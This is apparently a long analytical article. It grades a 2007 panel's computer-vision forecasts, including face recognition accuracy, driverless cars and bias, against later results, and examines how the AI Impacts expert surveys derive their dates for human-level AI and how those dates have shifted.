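Only the grade for self-driving cars depends on human-level performance alone. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to other American cities. Waymo's own published comparisons show that its cars have substantially fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, but the cars drive only where the company has prepared the service. If "mixed traffic" means any public road in any weather, the grade should be doubtful. Widespread use is still some way off, since most people can't hire or buy such a car.

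Waymo did not offer the public freeway rides until November 2025, after it had offered rides in city traffic. No panellist had predicted that freeways would come later than mixed traffic. A confused car can usually stop in a city, but at freeway speed it has less time to react, and stopping may cause a worse crash. Serious freeway crashes are also rare per mile, so a company needs a lot of driving to show that its cars avoid them. The panel's order did hold for cars with a human supervising. Driver-assistance systems handled freeways, which have no pedestrians and few surprises, long before they handled city streets.

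Artificial eyes have improved but are not yet mature. Argus II, a retinal implant with 60 electrodes, was approved in Europe in 2011 and in the United States in 2013. It let some blind people perceive light and rough shapes, but its manufacturer stopped producing it in 2019. A newer implant called PRIMA uses a two-millimetre chip under the retina, which receives images from a camera in a pair of glasses. In a trial reported in 2025, 26 of the 32 patients who completed a year could read appreciably more of an eye chart. These patients had lost their central vision to macular degeneration, and the vision they regained was coarse and colourless. The device arguably works for reading letters, but not as an artificial eye. The eight panellists who expected artificial eyes by 2030 could still be right.

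Companies now sell humanoid robots and are testing them in factories and warehouses, but few people have encountered one. These robots can recognise many objects, but understanding a cluttered kitchen well enough to work in it unsupervised is harder. The panel split five to five on whether this technology would mature by 2030, so its caution looks reasonable so far.

The forecast for "visual thinking systems", which the panel ranked last, is the hardest to grade. Since 2022, widely used image generators have produced pictures in almost any style from a written description. They can combine ideas that no photograph has combined, such as an astronaut on a horse, which is at least an imitation of "association". But the person who writes the description often supplies the idea, and the generator learned its styles from human artists. The item does not specify whether making a novel picture is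 enough to count as creative or whether the maker must also have something in mind. If the pictures are enough, eight of 11 panellists were badly wrong, and the one who answered "by 2014" because computers had already made art was using the better test.

### The count and the order

Pooling all the votes gives the number of advances the average panellist expected by each date. The 2026 figure in the table below rests on the assumption that the votes for 2023–2030 spread evenly over those eight years. The arrival dates are rougher estimates than the grades.

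| By the end of | Share of votes | Advances expected | Clearly reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 37% | 13 | 6 |
| 2022 | 69% | 24 | 16 |
| 2026 | 79% | 28 | 18 |
| 2030 | 89% | 31 | – |

Six of the predicted technologies had clearly arrived by 2014: inspection, motion capture, miniature sensors, computer-aided detection in medical scans, 3D structure from moving images and face detection. Two more, driving in mixed traffic and the natural interface, arrived after 2022. The natural interface dates from 2024, when chatbots became able to talk about what a phone's camera shows.

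On the strict count, the panel was too optimistic at every date. If all 11 doubtful cases also count, the 2026 total is 29, almost exactly what the panel expected. The panel was probably moderately too optimistic, expecting perhaps five too many of the 35 advances if half of the doubtful cases count.

The panel predicted the order of difficulty much less accurately than the total. Six of the 11 advances with the most votes for 2022 or earlier have clearly arrived, compared with seven of the 11 with the fewest. Skouson's difficulty labels are no more accurate if only clear arrivals count, with nine of the 17 "easiest" advances, three of the seven "moderately difficult" ones and six of the 11 "most difficult" ones having arrived. The panel's record improves if doubtful cases count as arrivals, since only one of the "easiest" advances has clearly failed, compared with five of the other 18.

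However, the panel had some idea of the order in which the advances that have arrived would do so. On average, 88% of the votes on advances reached by 2014 were for 2022 or earlier, compared with 65% for those reached from 2015 to 2022 and 50% for the two reached since. This is only suggestive, because there are 18 items and the dates are approximate.

The panel tended to be too optimistic about screens and sensors that engineers could build but few people wanted, and too pessimistic about recognition of faces, objects and traffic. The panellists were vision researchers, so they had no special knowledge of consumer demand. They underestimated recognition, their own subject, largely because of a change in method that at least one of them had ruled out.

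### The breakthrough that one panellist ruled out

One panellist expected cumulative progress in the two decades after 2007, with no fundamental breakthrough. In 2012 a convolutional neural network, a program that learns layers of visual features from labelled examples, won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Most of the field adopted the method within a few years.

NIST's face recognition tests show the effect on one task over time. NIST (2018) reported that searches of a large database failed to return the matching photograph 5% of the time in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. About 25 developers in the 2018 test beat the best algorithm of 2014, and all the top performers used convolutional networks. Purely cumulative progress would probably have produced a steadier decline in errors.

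The panellist has a partial defence, because the ideas behind these networks accumulated over decades, even though the results changed abruptly. NIST's Patrick Grother said that the networks "didn't exist five years ago", but only their use in the industry was that new. Researchers had developed convolutional networks by the late 1980s. Dechow recalls that AI could read handwritten characters in inspection systems during that decade, and John Merva, another of the magazine's advisers, remembers a neural-network inspection product from around 1996. Larger sets of labelled images and faster processors then made an old idea work far better. A forecast of dates depends on the results, and judged by those, the panellist was wrong.

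The same panellist thought that progress would require information from sensors other than ordinary cameras, but face recognition improved mainly on ordinary photographs. Another panellist's call for massively parallel computation looks better in hindsight, since graphics processors provided it. Others called for a comprehensive theory of machine learning and a full understanding of human vision, but the field advanced without either, and neither exists yet. Skouson himself recommended that the Air Force use public contests to promote AI because traditional funding had achieved little. The 2012 result came from a public contest, though the Air Force did not run it.

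### A trend line for face recognition

Skouson also made his own forecast by extrapolating a trend. NIST had set the field a goal of cutting face recognition errors tenfold between 2002 and 2006. He wrote that if errors fell tenfold every four years, computers in a laboratory would recognise faces from a group of four million with 99.998% accuracy by 2030. He added that the trend had too little history for him to be confident it would continue.

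The published figure doesn't follow from simple repetition. He put the 2002 systems at about 80% effective, an error rate of 20%. Dividing by ten every four years gives

error in year *t* = 20% × 10^(−(*t* − 2002) ÷ 4).

The error reaches 0.002%, and accuracy 99.998%, in 2018. By 2030 the error has fallen tenfold seven times instead of four, to 0.000002%, and accuracy is 99.999998%. Skouson may have used three of the seven reductions to allow for the group growing a thousandfold, from about 4,000 people to four million, which would leave four for accuracy. This is a guess, because he doesn't show such a step.

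Part of the tenfold gain came from better photographs. Both tests measured one-to-one matching, in which software decides whether two pictures show the same person. Route Fifty's *We can see clearly now* (2007) reports that, with false acceptances held to one in 1,000, systems wrongly rejected 20% of true matches in 2002 and 1% in 2006. *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Experimental Results* (Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues, 2009) shows that the 1% came from sharp pictures of 336 people, with about 400 pixels between the eyes. The researchers also ran the new software on the visa photographs from the 2002 test, which had about 75 pixels between the eyes. The best system wrongly rejected roughly 2.5% of true matches, and the next four around 5%. On the same pictures, the improvement was therefore about eightfold for the best system and fourfold for the next four.

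Face recognition also improved unusually fast in those four years. MIT Technology Review's *Better Face-Recognition Software* (2007) reported a tenfold improvement since 2002 and a hundredfold one since 1995, so the previous tenfold improvement had taken about seven years. Phillips, Grother and Micheals describe a thousandfold reduction in error over twenty years for frontal pictures in studio-like light, which is also roughly tenfold every seven years. At that slower pace, an error of 20% in 2002 falls to 0.002% in 2030. Skouson's published figure therefore fits the longer history better than his own rule.

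Here is his rule beside the measured results:

| Year | Tenfold rule | Measured error | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 20% | 20% | One-to-one matching |
| 2006 | 2% | 1% | One-to-one matching, sharper photographs |
| 2010 | 0.2% | 5% | Search of a large database |
| 2014 | 0.02% | 4% | Search of a large database |
| 2018 | 0.002% | 0.2% | Search of a large database |
| 2023 | about 0.0001% | 0.12% | Search of 12 million people |
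| 2026 | 0.00002% | 0.06% | Search of 12 million people |

The 2018 result comes from a collection of 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) describe the collection as reasonably well controlled. The 2023 figure is for Idemia, which matched 99.88% correctly, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. The Japanese company NEC (2026) reported the 0.06% figure from NIST's results of 13 February 2026. In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had placed first in the search of 12 million, but gave no error rate.

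Taken at face value, the 2026 error is 3,000 times what the tenfold rule predicts and 30 times the published figure for 2030. The comparison is unfair to the newer systems, because searching a database is much harder than comparing two photographs. Suppose software falsely accepts one pair of strangers in 1,000, as in the 2006 test. A search of 12 million people would then return about 12,000 wrong names. To raise a false alarm in only one search in 1,000, it could accept roughly one wrong pair in 12 billion. (This treats a search as a series of separate comparisons, which not every system performs.)

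The searches also differ in type. In what NIST calls investigation, the software always returns its best candidates and a person checks them, so the error rate counts only failures to rank the right face first. In identification, the software must also return no match when no face scores above a threshold. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses. NIST's 2018 figure comes from investigation tests, while NEC took its figure from identification tests and didn't give the false alarm rate. The fall from 0.2% to 0.06% may therefore understate the gain.

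To reach 0.002% by 2030, the error would have to fall thirtyfold in four years, faster than it fell during the shift to neural networks from 2014 to 2018. The best reported error halved between 2023 and 2026. At that pace it would be a little over 0.02% in 2030, for an accuracy of about 99.98%. The error may also have a floor, because better software can't recover details that a photograph doesn't contain. NIST (2019) found miss rates near 0.1% for good photographs in galleries of 12 million, and attributed many of the remaining misses to ageing, injury and poor images.

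### Faces that do not cooperate

The low error rates apply to people who face the camera. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) reports that they come mostly from excellent mugshots taken with an attendant present. Systems can perform worse in the field. According to Skouson, Tampa's police found their system only 61.4% effective in an early field trial in 2003, a year after laboratory systems had reached about 80%.

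Side views were still difficult in 2020. Paravision's software had one of the best results, but its white paper *NIST FRVT 1:N Face Recognition Performance Assessment* reports that it missed 39% of them when false alarms were limited to one search in 1,000. Poor images from ordinary webcams have become much easier. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reports that in March 2025 the company Keyless put the right person first in 99.93% of searches of 1.6 million mugshots and ranked only 11th. That was an investigation test, with no penalty for false alarms, and people usually face a webcam.

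Human performance is a surprisingly low standard for recognizing unfamiliar faces. Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues showed 26 students 80 pairs of unfamiliar faces, each for two seconds, with one picture taken in controlled light and the other in uncontrolled light. At the strictest setting that allowed a comparison, six of seven algorithms did at least as well as the students. The researchers called algorithms and humans comparable for faces in uncontrolled light, while MIT Technology Review concluded that the best algorithms beat most humans. NIST released these results in March 2007, a month before the date on Skouson's report. Read literally, the panel's definition therefore made one kind of face recognition arguably mature before the panel's forecasts were published. People do far better with faces they know, and most panellists probably had that kind of recognition in mind.

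Recognition of uncooperative people counts as achieved because it is widely used. Police forces in China, London and elsewhere compare passers-by with watchlists, and NEC says its technology is used at about 300 airports, though many of the passengers it identifies there are cooperating. Five of the 11 panellists expected uncooperative recognition by 2022, and they were right about its use. How well the systems perform on a crowded street is much less certain, because the best public tests measure performance on an easier task.

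### Warnings about bias and public acceptance

The study's warning that biometrics might work better for one race or sex than for another was among its most accurate predictions. NIST later found that the accuracy of face recognition varied with sex, age and race or country of birth, according to Defense Daily's *NIST Study Finds Demographics Make a Difference in Face Recognition Algorithms*. This can happen when software uses the same match threshold for everyone but gives strangers from one group higher similarity scores than strangers from another, which leads to more false matches in the first group.

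Face recognition has seriously harmed some people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. One of those arrested, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used the technology from 2012 to 2020 and wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods. The federation treats software errors as only one cause of such harms. The technology's failure rate can't be calculated from the nine arrests, because nobody knows how many searches police made or how many mistakes went unrecorded.

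Idemia claims to be in the top tier for fairness in false positives in the 2026 test. Even if the best systems have become much fairer, an agency may be using an older or worse one. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* says that differences found in one-to-one matching carry over to database searches that work by repeated one-to-one comparison, but that other search systems need to be tested separately.

The warnings about public acceptance proved right for some technologies and wrong for others. People quickly adopted face recognition for unlocking their phones, but several American cities restricted its use by police. Since February 2025, European law has also banned most live face identification by police in public places. Skouson suggested that Americans would accept biometrics to verify their identity more readily than surveillance of their activities, which has proved fairly accurate.

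The fear about driverless cars was that society would not tolerate their mistakes. In 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had first struck. General Motors stopped funding the service the following year. Waymo's cars have also crashed, but its service has kept growing. One serious accident and the company's dealings with regulators afterward can evidently end a service, but the public has not rejected driverless cars altogether.

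The panel's most common worry, a lack of money, proved largely unfounded. One panellist complained that industry did not consider computer vision worth the investment. Eleven years later, 39 developers, all but one of them companies, submitted 127 algorithms to NIST's face recognition test.

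## How the AI Impacts surveys turn answers into dates

Skouson's panellists put each advance into one of a few long periods, and anyone can recount their votes. The best-known forecasts of human-level AI are harder to check. When a newspaper reports that AI researchers expect machines to outperform people at everything by 2047, that year is calculated from the answers of well over a thousand people and may not be any researcher's own answer.

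AI Impacts calculates the dates from its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which it ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. One question asks when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible, which is when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another asks the same about full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Almost all the 2023 questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so new wording can't explain a change in the dates.

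### Invitations and answers

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 it used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2016, 352 people responded, 21% of those contacted. In 2022, AI Impacts contacted a random half of the previous year's authors, and 738 responded. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal.

Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names for the 2023 round and found email addresses for 20,066. Of these, 18,459 addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. In a pilot, people offered $50 responded at a much higher rate than people offered nothing, so the researchers extended the offer to everyone. They kept the invitations vague about the subject to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on it.

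AI Impacts ran the 2024 round in December but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of authors from the same six venues and received 2,052 answers, about 10%. It then removed the answers from people it had invited by mistake, apparently nearly a quarter of the total, which left 1,580.

A low response rate biases a survey's results only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. In the journal version of their paper, Grace and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates in 2023. This suggests that the mix of respondents was fairly representative, but the nonrespondents' opinions are still unknown.

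The invitation list leaves out people who build AI systems at companies but don't publish. Portfolio reports that the researchers think staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since these companies publish less and less at the six venues. The heads of those companies usually expect faster progress than surveyed experts do. If their staff agree with them, a complete sample would give earlier dates.

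### Two ways to ask for a date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. A random half of them receive the fixed-probabilities form, which asks how many years it will take until the chance of HLMI is 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half receive the fixed-years form, which asks how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. (Most other questions on this form use 50 years instead of 40. The difference began as a mistake in an earlier round, and AI Impacts kept it so that the rounds would match.)

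Suppose a respondent in October 2023 has the fixed-probabilities form and answers 5, 20 and 50 years. Tom Adamczewski's re-analysis of the 2023 data for AI Impacts, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), shows that these were the median answers to the three questions. The respondent's dates are 2028, 2043 and 2073.

On the fixed-years form, the median answers for HLMI were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. On the fixed-probabilities form, the typical respondent gave it an even chance within 20 years. Grace and colleagues also find a twofold gap after fitting and pooling all the curves, with even odds after 17 years on the fixed-probabilities form and 34 on the fixed-years form. Respondents got one form or the other at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views on average. The difference must come almost entirely from how the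 question was asked.

The effect has appeared in every round that Grace and colleagues report, and also in forecasts for single occupations. On the fixed-years form, the median respondent gave machines an even chance of being able to replace shop assistants by 2043. On the other form, about 85% of respondents gave an earlier date for an even chance. One possible reason is that people who see 10, 20 and 40 years on the fixed-years form may assume that distances of this size are reasonable and spread their probability over them. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

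### From three answers to a curve

Before fitting, the researchers correct or remove faulty answers. In 2023, they deleted answers from 196 people who gave lower probabilities for later years, which is impossible for an event that only has to happen *by* a given year. They subtracted 2023 when someone typed "2033" instead of "10", and entered 100 million years when someone wrote "never".

They then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, because the two forms ask about different years and probabilities and can't be combined otherwise. They use the gamma distribution, in which the probability that the milestone has arrived after *t* years is

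F(*t*) = (1 ÷ Γ(*k*)) × ∫ *x*^(*k* − 1) e^(−*x*) d*x*, with *x* running from 0 to *t* ÷ θ.

The number *k* sets the curve's shape, θ stretches it along the time axis, and the constant Γ(*k*) makes it level off at 100%. A computer searches for the *k* and θ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the person's three probabilities.

A curve with *k* = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 years closely fits the answers of the respondent who said 5, 20 and 50 years. It gives 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 88% after 50. It also gives probabilities for years she wasn't asked about, such as 16% by 2030. A straight line between her first two points would have given 15%, so the exact curve matters little in her case.

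Other answers fit less well. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through any two of a person's points but usually not all three. Adamczewski found that it often matched two points and missed the third. One respondent gave HLMI or a similar milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of it not arriving by then from 10% to 0.02%. The fitting rule allows this because it penalizes a gap of a few percentage points equally near 50% and near 100%.

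Adamczewski judges that the gamma curves fit extremely poorly for more than 15% of the responses he examined. He replaced them with curves of his own design that pass through all three points exactly, and the pooled forecast hardly changed. His method is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves. He also tried a different fitting rule and several other standard curves, again with little effect. Most of the original fits were acceptable, and he says he doesn't fully understand why the bad ones have so little effect on the pooled forecast.

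### Pooling two experts

Once each respondent has a curve, the researchers average the probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. Another method is to take the median of the respondents' dates for a given probability. The two methods can give very different results.

Suppose Anna's probability of HLMI rises in a straight line from zero in 2023 to 100% in 2043, while Ben's rises in a straight line to 100% in 2223. With only two experts, the median date is halfway between their two dates.

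| Probability | Anna's date | Ben's date | Averaging probabilities | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2025 | 2043 | 2027 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2033 | 2123 | 2041 | 2078 |
| 90% | 2041 | 2203 | 2183 | 2122 |

By 2041 Anna's probability is 91% and Ben's is 9%, so the average is 50%. The median of their dates for even odds is 37 years later, even though it is based on the same answers. Averaging the probabilities is equivalent to picking one of the two experts at random and using that expert's curve. The pooled curve is wider because it includes both Anna's expectation of early arrival and Ben's expectation of a long wait. The median gives a narrower curve, which makes the group look more certain than it is.

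Adamczewski finds the same pattern in the real answers. For every milestone he checked, the median curve starts below the average curve and later overtakes it. With hundreds of respondents, the median can follow a middle person, and it gives the same result whether one takes it over dates or over probabilities.

Averaging the dates themselves would be useless. On the fixed-probabilities form, a few extreme answers raised the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation to about 784,000 years, compared with a median of 70 years.

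Some forecasters prefer another kind of average, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. If one expert says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric one is about 3.2%. If the second expert says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric one falls to about 1%. Adamczewski couldn't use this method directly because many of the fitted curves reach 0% or 100%, and a single such value determines the result. He calculates that the ordinary average is roughly what the geometric one would be if every probability below 10% were counted as 10% and every one above 90% as 90%. Using the ordinary average therefore discards a lot of information, since the survey asks specifically for people's 10% and 90% dates.

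### What moves the result

Adamczewski's preferred analysis uses his exact curves, takes medians and combines the answers on HLMI with those on full automation, giving the two questions equal weight. These are his results beside his reconstruction of the original ones:

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
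| Original method, full automation | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both questions | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The published 50% date for full automation is 2116, so his reconstruction differs by six years.)

He changed several things at once, but his figures show roughly how much each one matters. The choice of curve has almost no effect. The pooling method has little effect on the 50% dates, since he says each question on its own gives a very similar year under his method. Nearly all of the shift from 2047 to 2073 must therefore come from combining the two questions.

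The pooling method matters much more for later dates. In 2110 the two original curves are at 80% and 50%, which average to 65%. If Adamczewski had combined the questions but kept averaging probabilities, the group would not have reached 80% until well after 2110. With medians, it reaches 80% in 2103. The estimated date when full automation is nearly certain therefore depends heavily on a technical choice, and Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that his choice is the better one.

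He is much more confident about showing how far the experts disagree. The original charts have a band for sampling error, but he shades the middle half of individual curves instead. A quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half ran from 25% to 100%. A band containing 95% of the curves would have covered almost the whole chart.

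This doesn't change the dates, but it does change how readers should interpret them. The respondents themselves may not know how divided they are. When Grace and colleagues asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

### Tasks and occupations

In the 2023 round, the 50% date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour. In the 2024 round, according to Portfolio, the dates were 2042 and 2098. The gap had narrowed from 69 years to 56, but it is still very hard to justify. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it seems they can also do every job, since jobs are made up of tasks. Full automation should then arrive no later than HLMI, yet respondents in all four rounds have placed it more than half a century after HLMI.

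The forecast for 2030 depends on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, the pooled curve for HLMI reached a 10% probability in 2027 and 20% in 2031, which implies about 17% by 2030. The curve for full automation did not reach 10% until 2037.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause but offer several possibilities. Respondents may not see occupations as simply bundles of tasks. They may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may be forecasting when employers will adopt the machines. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before the question on full automation, respondents also estimate when four particular occupations will be automated, then name one they expect to be among the last automated.

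The instruction about disruption can't explain much of the gap. The chance of HLMI reaches 50% by 2047 if science is undisturbed, while the chance of full automation is only 20% by 2051. If disruption alone explained the difference, respondents would have to put the chance of an undisturbed few decades at no more than 40%, since 40% × 50% = 20%. They would have to believe that a war or some other disaster will probably stop AI research before 2051. A few may believe this, but it would be strange if most of them did.

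Physical work is also a doubtful explanation. When respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91), the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). Many respondents were evidently thinking of jobs like their own. This makes the preceding questions a more likely explanation, because a respondent who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for automating all jobs. Someone answering the HLMI question hasn't been prompted to think of hard cases, and may picture typical tasks even though the definition covers every task.

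The researchers made a third estimate by asking respondents how far their own area of AI had advanced towards human level since they began working in it, then projecting that pace forward. The median projection, which Grace and colleagues report in the journal version, reached human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation. This somewhat favours the earlier HLMI date, but each projection covers only one area of research, and the last area to reach human level could take far longer than the median one.

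The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, discusses the 2023 round under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". Grace and colleagues count such large effects of wording as evidence that even the pooled answers are not an accurate guide. But the gap does not necessarily mean that any individual was inconsistent, because the researchers generally gave variant questions to different random groups.

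Adamczewski combines HLMI and full automation because he treats them as two wordings of one question. He worries that readers otherwise pick the date they like. He checked 20 articles citing the 2023 results, and seven gave a date for HLMI or full automation. Six of these gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. He also points out that the original analysis already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms, whose results differ by a factor of two.

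His argument is good on citations but weaker on the merged date. The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms are about the same event, but the HLMI and full automation questions have different definitions, and only one includes an instruction to ignore disruption. The equal weighting is also a choice, and putting more weight on HLMI would move the result back towards 2047. Quoting both dates and noting that they should be nearly the same is more informative than quoting 2073.

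### How much of the shift is a change of opinion

The 50% date for HLMI has moved 19 years earlier since the first round:

| Round | Answers on HLMI | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 461 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | – | – | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts first published the 2022 date as 2059. Small changes to the code and better data cleaning later turned it into 2060, so processing of this kind is worth about a year. (The journal version also gives 2136 instead of 2138 for full automation in the 2016 round.)

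Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving hardly changed, but the wait until that date fell from 45 years to about 37. The 10% date moved four years later, from 2025 to 2029. The year 2025 has now passed without HLMI, an outcome the 2016 respondents considered 90% likely.

The largest shift, 13 years, came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. The 2023 survey also covered six venues instead of two and had almost four times as many respondents. Grace and colleagues looked separately at the 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences and found that their opinions were very similar to everyone else's, so the new venues can't explain much of the shift.

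Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test, which sets aside the most extreme answers before comparing averages, to compare the fixed-probabilities answers from the two years. If opinion had not changed, a difference as large as the one they found would occur about once in 10,000 surveys. The mix of question forms doesn't explain the difference either, because even the fixed-years form, which produces later dates, gave 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years for both forms together in 2022.

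The respondents' backgrounds could have changed in other ways. The biggest difference Grace and colleagues report is by region. In 2023, people who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. If their share of the sample had grown by 20 percentage points since 2022, the pooled date would have moved by only about two years (0.2 × 11). Even if their share had risen from zero to 100%, the date would have moved by 11 years, less than the 13-year shift in the survey. Most of the shift therefore probably happened because researchers who publish at these venues changed their minds, though forecasts for particular tasks moved by only a year on average.

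The five-year shift in 2024 is less certain. The venues were the same, but the response rate fell by a third and AI Impacts discarded many answers. Portfolio reports no significance test for the change and no breakdown by question form. The regional difference alone could produce a five-year shift only if the share of Asian-educated respondents had risen by about 45 percentage points in fourteen months, which is hard to believe. A smaller rise, together with a change in who chose to reply, could explain some of the shift. The loss of company researchers from the sample probably reduced the measured shift, so the real one may be larger.

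The dates for full automation are less reliable. They moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023, and the 2016 and 2022 dates are based on only 97 and 202 answers. The 2023 shift passes the same kind of significance test as the HLMI shift, but by a smaller margin.

Each round surveys a new set of authors, so these comparisons don't follow the same people over time, unlike a separate 2019 survey that recontacted earlier respondents. The latest answers are also two years old and predate all the AI systems released in 2025 and 2026, so they may no longer match what the same researchers would say today.

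## What surveyed researchers expected of vision and other tasks

The AI Impacts surveys also cover much narrower tasks than HLMI, and many of the dates forecast for those tasks have passed. The 2016 list in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* had 32 tasks, from recognising a platypus to winning at poker. Each respondent gave dates for only a few tasks, so the forecast for each task is based on answers from 24 to 52 people. The 2023 survey kept all 32 tasks, with minor edits, and added seven. Grace and colleagues received around 250 answers for each task.

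### Vision tasks and four others

Three of the tasks test vision directly. One-shot learning requires a system to "see only one labeled image of a new object" and then recognise the object in real-world scenes as well as a typical person can. For example, a system shown one picture of a platypus should recognise platypuses in nature photographs. The system may train on labelled images of other objects. In 2016, neural networks often needed hundreds of examples of each new category.

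In the grouping task, a system sorts pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes after training on completely different classes. It must separate teapots from kettles, for example, but doesn't have to name either class. In the filmed-scene task, a system builds a 3D model from a short video and uses the model to produce a convincing new video from a different viewpoint. The survey's example is a walk through a house along a very different path from the one filmed.

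Four other tasks provide a contrast:

- **Translation:** translate most types of text, in most popular languages, about as well as someone who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating.
- **Coding:** write concise, readable Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list, given a specification and some worked examples.
- **Mathematics:** "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top journals would publish, and come up with the theorems too.
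- **Laundry:** fold it "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee".

| Task | 2016 round, 50% date | 2016, typical 10% and 90% dates | 2019 survey, typical 50% date | 2023 round, 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot learning | 2025 | 2020 and 2036 | 2029 | By 2033 |
| Grouping new objects | By 2026 | 2018 and 2023 | 2024 | By 2033 |
| Filmed scene from a new angle | 2028 | – | – | By 2033 |
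| Translation | 2024 | 2019 and 2031 | 2024 | By 2033 |
| Simple Python code | 2024 | 2019 and 2036 | 2029 | By 2033 |
| Research mathematics | 2059 | 2026 and 2106 | 2039 | 2045 |
| Folding laundry | 2022 | 2018 and 2026 | 2029 | By 2033 |

The 50% dates for the 2016 and 2023 rounds come from pooled curves. "By 2033" is an upper limit. Grace and colleagues name the six tasks that the 2023 respondents expected to take more than ten years, and research mathematics is the only one of the six in this table. The two middle columns give median answers from people who had the fixed-probabilities form. Zhang and colleagues published these medians for 2016 and for their own 2019 survey. Only 10 to 26 people answered about each task on that form, so a difference of a few years means little.

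After ChatGPT appeared, the expected dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks included in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and later for the other 11.

### What has happened to the seven tasks

The filmed-scene task was achieved before its forecast date. In 2020 researchers introduced neural radiance fields, in which a network learns the colour and density of each point in a scene from ordinary pictures and can then render the scene from new positions. A faster method, Gaussian splatting, followed in 2023. Neither method can recover a wall that was never filmed, but the task only requires the video to be realistic, and generative models can invent a plausible wall.

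The image-grouping task also appears to have been achieved. Researchers have trained systems on most of the ImageNet categories, and the systems then sorted pictures from the remaining categories with high accuracy. The task description requires pictures to be grouped "correctly" but doesn't specify a minimum accuracy.

One-shot learning is harder to judge. The platypus is no longer a useful test, because a modern vision model was almost certainly trained on thousands of pictures of them. A fair test needs objects that are absent from the training data, and outsiders usually can't check what a commercial model was trained on. Current models can often find an unfamiliar object from one reference picture, but it is much less clear whether they can do so as reliably as a person when the object is in bad light or seen from behind.

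AI systems comfortably meet the survey's descriptions of translation and simple coding. The translation task requires them only to match a bilingual person who is unskilled at translation, not a professional. Language models have written working quicksort programs since about 2021. They had seen many such programs in training, but the task's wording allows that.

Whether AI has reached the mathematics milestone is in dispute, which is surprising for a task that respondents gave a 50% chance of being achieved by 2059. AI systems had proved new results by late 2026. The dispute is over whether they do so "routinely and autonomously", and whether the systems or their users chose the theorems. If AI has reached the milestone, it did so at about the date by which the typical respondent gave it a 10% chance.

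The typical respondent on the fixed-probabilities form was 90% sure that a robot would match shop staff at folding laundry by 2026. Several companies have shown robots folding clothes, but there doesn't appear to be a public test in which one matched shop staff.

### The 20 tasks expected by 2026

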